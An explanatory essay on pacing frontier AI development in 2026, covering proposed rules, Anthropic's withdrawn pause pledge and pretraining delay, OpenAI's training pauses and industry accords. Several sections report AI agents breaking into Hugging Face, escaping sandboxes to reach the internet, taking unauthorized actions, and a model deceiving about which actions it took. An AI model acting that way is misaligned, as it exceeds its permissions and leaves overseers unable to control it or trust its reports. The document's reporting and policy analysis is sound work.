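Some critics think no slowdown would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need for a waiting period, but lawmakers would still need a measurable criterion for which training runs it covers.

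### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Freedom Bunker also reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that frontier developers can afford many lawyers, so rules written for them would let them shape the law and keep newcomers out. He also sees the regulator as a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it off.

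Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has pushed for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. The most direct reply to that accusation in his November proposals is that the law would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. In its June framework, Anthropic also warned against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power.

The exemption protects a company while it stays small, but not when it is about to reach the frontier. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the government's tests with public money or charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

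Some of the proposed rules would restrict the leading companies more than their challengers. Only a company that advances the frontier has to wait before using its new model for research, and a common limit on loss or capability would let companies that haven't reached it catch up. But the limit would also stop challengers from overtaking the leaders, who would keep their customers and data centers in the meantime. Whether the rules favour incumbents therefore depends largely on who sets the thresholds and how soon they change them. Le Pogam's point about the regulator is harder to answer fully. A defined procedure and independent evaluators would limit an agency's discretion, and letting states set stricter rules, as Amodei wants, would provide a safeguard if the federal agency were lax. Developers would still need protection from an agency that blocks models for political reasons, so the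 law would also need to provide a quick appeal to a court.

### Conditions for one planned run

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law or an agreement to write its own conditions. Take the one whose small models predicted an 8% success rate at a dangerous task, with a range from 6.1% to 10.3%, and which considers 10% dangerous. It has also forecast a final loss of 0.72, give or take 0.01. Its conditions might be these:

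| Decision | What must be true | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining | The weights are secure, and safeguards are due before the earliest finishing date | Either is behind schedule |
| Continue after each checkpoint | Loss and test scores are within the forecast | Loss below 0.71, or a success rate above 10.3% |
| Start reinforcement learning | Outside reviewers have accepted the safety case | An escape from the sandbox, or a monitor that misses planted goals |
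| Use the model for research | Tests of the finished model are complete, and any waiting period is over | A result that the safety case didn't anticipate |

A checkpoint loss below 0.71 means the forecast was wrong, though not necessarily that the model has become dangerous. The developer should repeat the capability tests before using more computation.

The document should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. People who want to continue benefit from delayed tests if the run goes ahead unless someone proves a danger, but they have a reason to finish the tests on time if it stops unless someone shows that the conditions hold. The person who decides should have the authority to leave the chips idle and shouldn't be responsible for the model's release date.

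## Keeping to the plan while competitors advance

A developer finds out how firm its conditions are when keeping them would let a rival get ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this pressure in 2026. Each stopped some training or held back a model for safety reasons, but most of the stops lasted only a few weeks, and Anthropic also withdrew a written promise to pause.

### A pledge withdrawn and a model held back

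The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense if a pause without a lead leaves a less careful company at the frontier. But it makes the condition for pausing harder to check, because that condition now depends on how far behind rivals are. A company that wants to continue also has a reason to judge its lead small.

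Anthropic did hold back a model at about the same time. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The four-month delay was longer than any of the training pauses that followed.

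By June, Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

### Pauses after agents misbehaved

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and training pauses automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

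Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that, after the incidents it disclosed in July, the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. The pause didn't cover lower-risk environments. Most of the paused training had restarted by the announcement, and the rest was waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

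Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet fixed security criteria before returning to its old work. A training pause could end the same way, once teams meet criteria that staff have known from the start.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.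 OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October.

The August pause, for which OpenAI had committed to two weeks, had apparently left some of these escape routes open. The September pause ended after the company had tested its defences by attacking them and repaired what failed. Ending a pause with a test gives better evidence that it is safe to continue than ending it after a fixed time.

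Outsiders had little chance to check either pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

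### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, during the second pause, news came that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose training it had not paused. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

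OpenAI dropped this version but planned to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models, so it lost mainly the later training and some time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he is right, the cancellation is weaker evidence that safety can override competition, since a company has commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that misleads its customers.

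### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without a preceding incident. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that the next generation needed better weight protection and alignment than it had at the time. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will postpone the run again if the improvements aren't sufficient in January.

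Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what the company is doing with the time. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its training environments and pretraining data. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it assesses how safe the algorithm is and how easy it is to monitor. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total includes work from before the announcement and doesn't show how serious the issues were.

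Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day wait. Staff can use a new model for safety and security research during that time, once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone also decides when the safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to post-training, as it would have anyway. Another replies that someone inside would probably speak out if such a public claim were false.

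There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in its prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus can't show that the run would otherwise have started in November.

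### What rivals released, and what customers did

Google kept releasing models during this period. The newest, Gemini 4 Neon, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* and promised frontier-level performance in complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of combined benchmarks, one point above Google's previous model.

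Only GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Neon. OpenAI was therefore still near the top of the ranking seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when it would otherwise have begun pretraining its next model. Both companies slowed work on future models while continuing to sell new ones.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back any new top model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released one or someone else caught up. He wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing it, because an official commitment could raise legal concerns. By 18 November both companies had released new top models.

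Evidence about customers is scarce. Anthropic can't have lost many of them to the pretraining delay yet, because the delayed model would have reached them only after months of training. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the buyers could already read about the delay in the prospectus. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei published his essay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

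Price would also make any loss of customers hard to interpret. In Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Neon scored 59, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58. An average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. A customer who switched to Google in November could have done so for the price alone. A better test would compare what the same customers spent with each company before and after GPT-6.1 failed to appear in October.

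### How much of a lead six weeks uses

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The cost depends on whether rivals slow down too:

share of the lead used = (own delay − rival's delay) / lead

If a developer with a three-month (13-week) lead delays alone for six weeks, it loses 46% of that lead and keeps seven weeks. If its rival loses 11 days in the same period, as OpenAI did in September, the developer loses 34% of its lead. If the rival also delays for six weeks, the lead doesn't change.

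| Lead before the delay | Lead after six weeks alone | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 2 weeks behind | all of it |
| 3 months | 7 weeks | 46% |
| 6 months | 20 weeks | 23% |
| 12 months | 46 weeks | 12% |

When a new model doubles the speed of research, the trial wait sets a developer back by only one week more than the six-week delay does, and the two measures together use 54% of a three-month lead. A developer with that lead would fall behind during its third delay if it delayed every generation by six weeks and its rivals never delayed.

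Delaying the start of a training run doesn't always delay its finish by as much. Anthropic expected that in December it would have all the chips it is renting from SpaceXAI. Suppose that a run would take 100 days on the chips available in November, and that by January the company can use one and a half times as many. A run starting on 20 November would finish on 28 February. One starting on 1 January would take 67 days and finish on 9 March. Starting six weeks later would delay the finish by only nine days, or about 10% of a three-month lead. The actual delay depends on how Anthropic divides the new chips between training and customers.

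### The argument for delaying alone

Amodei's case for acting first rests on what he calls a Race to the Top. He argues in the second part of his essay that if one company shows a responsible practice is possible, others will copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

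OpenAI has matched one of Anthropic's promises, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This fits his theory, but a company can admit evaluators without stopping a training run. It's too early to tell whether any rival will copy the pretraining delay or the 14-day wait.

Some critics want Anthropic to stop improving its models for a few months, even if nobody follows at once. They think such a sacrifice would convince governments that the danger is real, as the decision to hold back Mythos partly did, and would put pressure on rivals whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. They also doubt that keeping Anthropic in front is worth much. If advanced AI can solve alignment, they argue, any company in the lead would use it for that, since none wants to lose control of its models, and if alignment is too hard for all of them, it doesn't matter which one leads.

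### The argument against delaying alone

In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome. He concludes that a company in this position should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else.

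Dearnaley's numbers leave out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to slow down. Suppose a joint slowdown would give a 95% chance of a good outcome. Stopping alone would then be better than continuing if it had more than a 57% chance of bringing about that slowdown. Dearnaley also assumes that Anthropic gets there first if it continues. If it has only an even chance of doing so, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping is better if it has more than a 29% chance of bringing about the slowdown. So the disagreement is mostly about how rivals and governments would react.

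Opponents of a unilateral stop think that the reaction would be weak and that a company can do it only once. If Anthropic stopped over a general worry and restarted months later with little to show for it, people would probably take its next warning less seriously. They also expect a stop to work better later, when more researchers at other companies share the worry.

These objections are much stronger against stopping than against a short delay. A company with a three-month lead can delay for six weeks and still be ahead, and it can do so once more before its lead is gone.

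### The argument for delaying only together

Several of the same people think that a developer can't gain enough time by delaying alone. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology with bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out attacks, so researchers can learn far more from them.

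He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers this time while letting them keep their commercial position and the United States keep its lead. But some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than case-by-case decisions.

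Supporters of a joint slowdown want different things. Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most of the people he knows who signed the letter on pacing want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a stated level of capability. It suggests that US regulation may be a good start, even before an international agreement.

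Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would apply even if every developer paused. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition for market share and investors is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection is a good reason to leave the decision about a slowdown to someone who doesn't profit from it.

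### Those who reject slowing down

The US administration has refused to slow AI development. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that President Trump made this vow days after saying that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes". This matters for developers who want to act only together, because their plans depend on government support.

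Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in the same month that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a model that isn't ready while the others continue. That works for faults that a company finds and would want to fix anyway, but less well when the companies that continue gain customers and the public bears most of the risk.

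### Joint efforts, and whom they bind

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* in the summer of 2026. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed it within hours. According to an online summary, the letter's premise is that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it doesn't commit the signers to slow down.

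| Effort | Who takes part | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Employees of four companies; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | A request for tools to slow development if needed | Nobody |
| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, in law |
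| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's | Each company, by its own promise |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (working title) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Common safety standards | Nobody yet; planned for early 2027 |

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

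Embedded evaluators could do the most to make a delay by a single company credible. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company gives them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Even limited access could settle some of the doubts about Anthropic's delay. If the company gave the evaluators the planned start date, the criteria for starting and a record of how it uses its largest clusters, they could confirm, without publishing anything a rival could use, whether it waited. They could also tell from these records whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days.

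A court could impose a stop that a company can't end by itself. According to Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz isn't sure the case has merit. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company.
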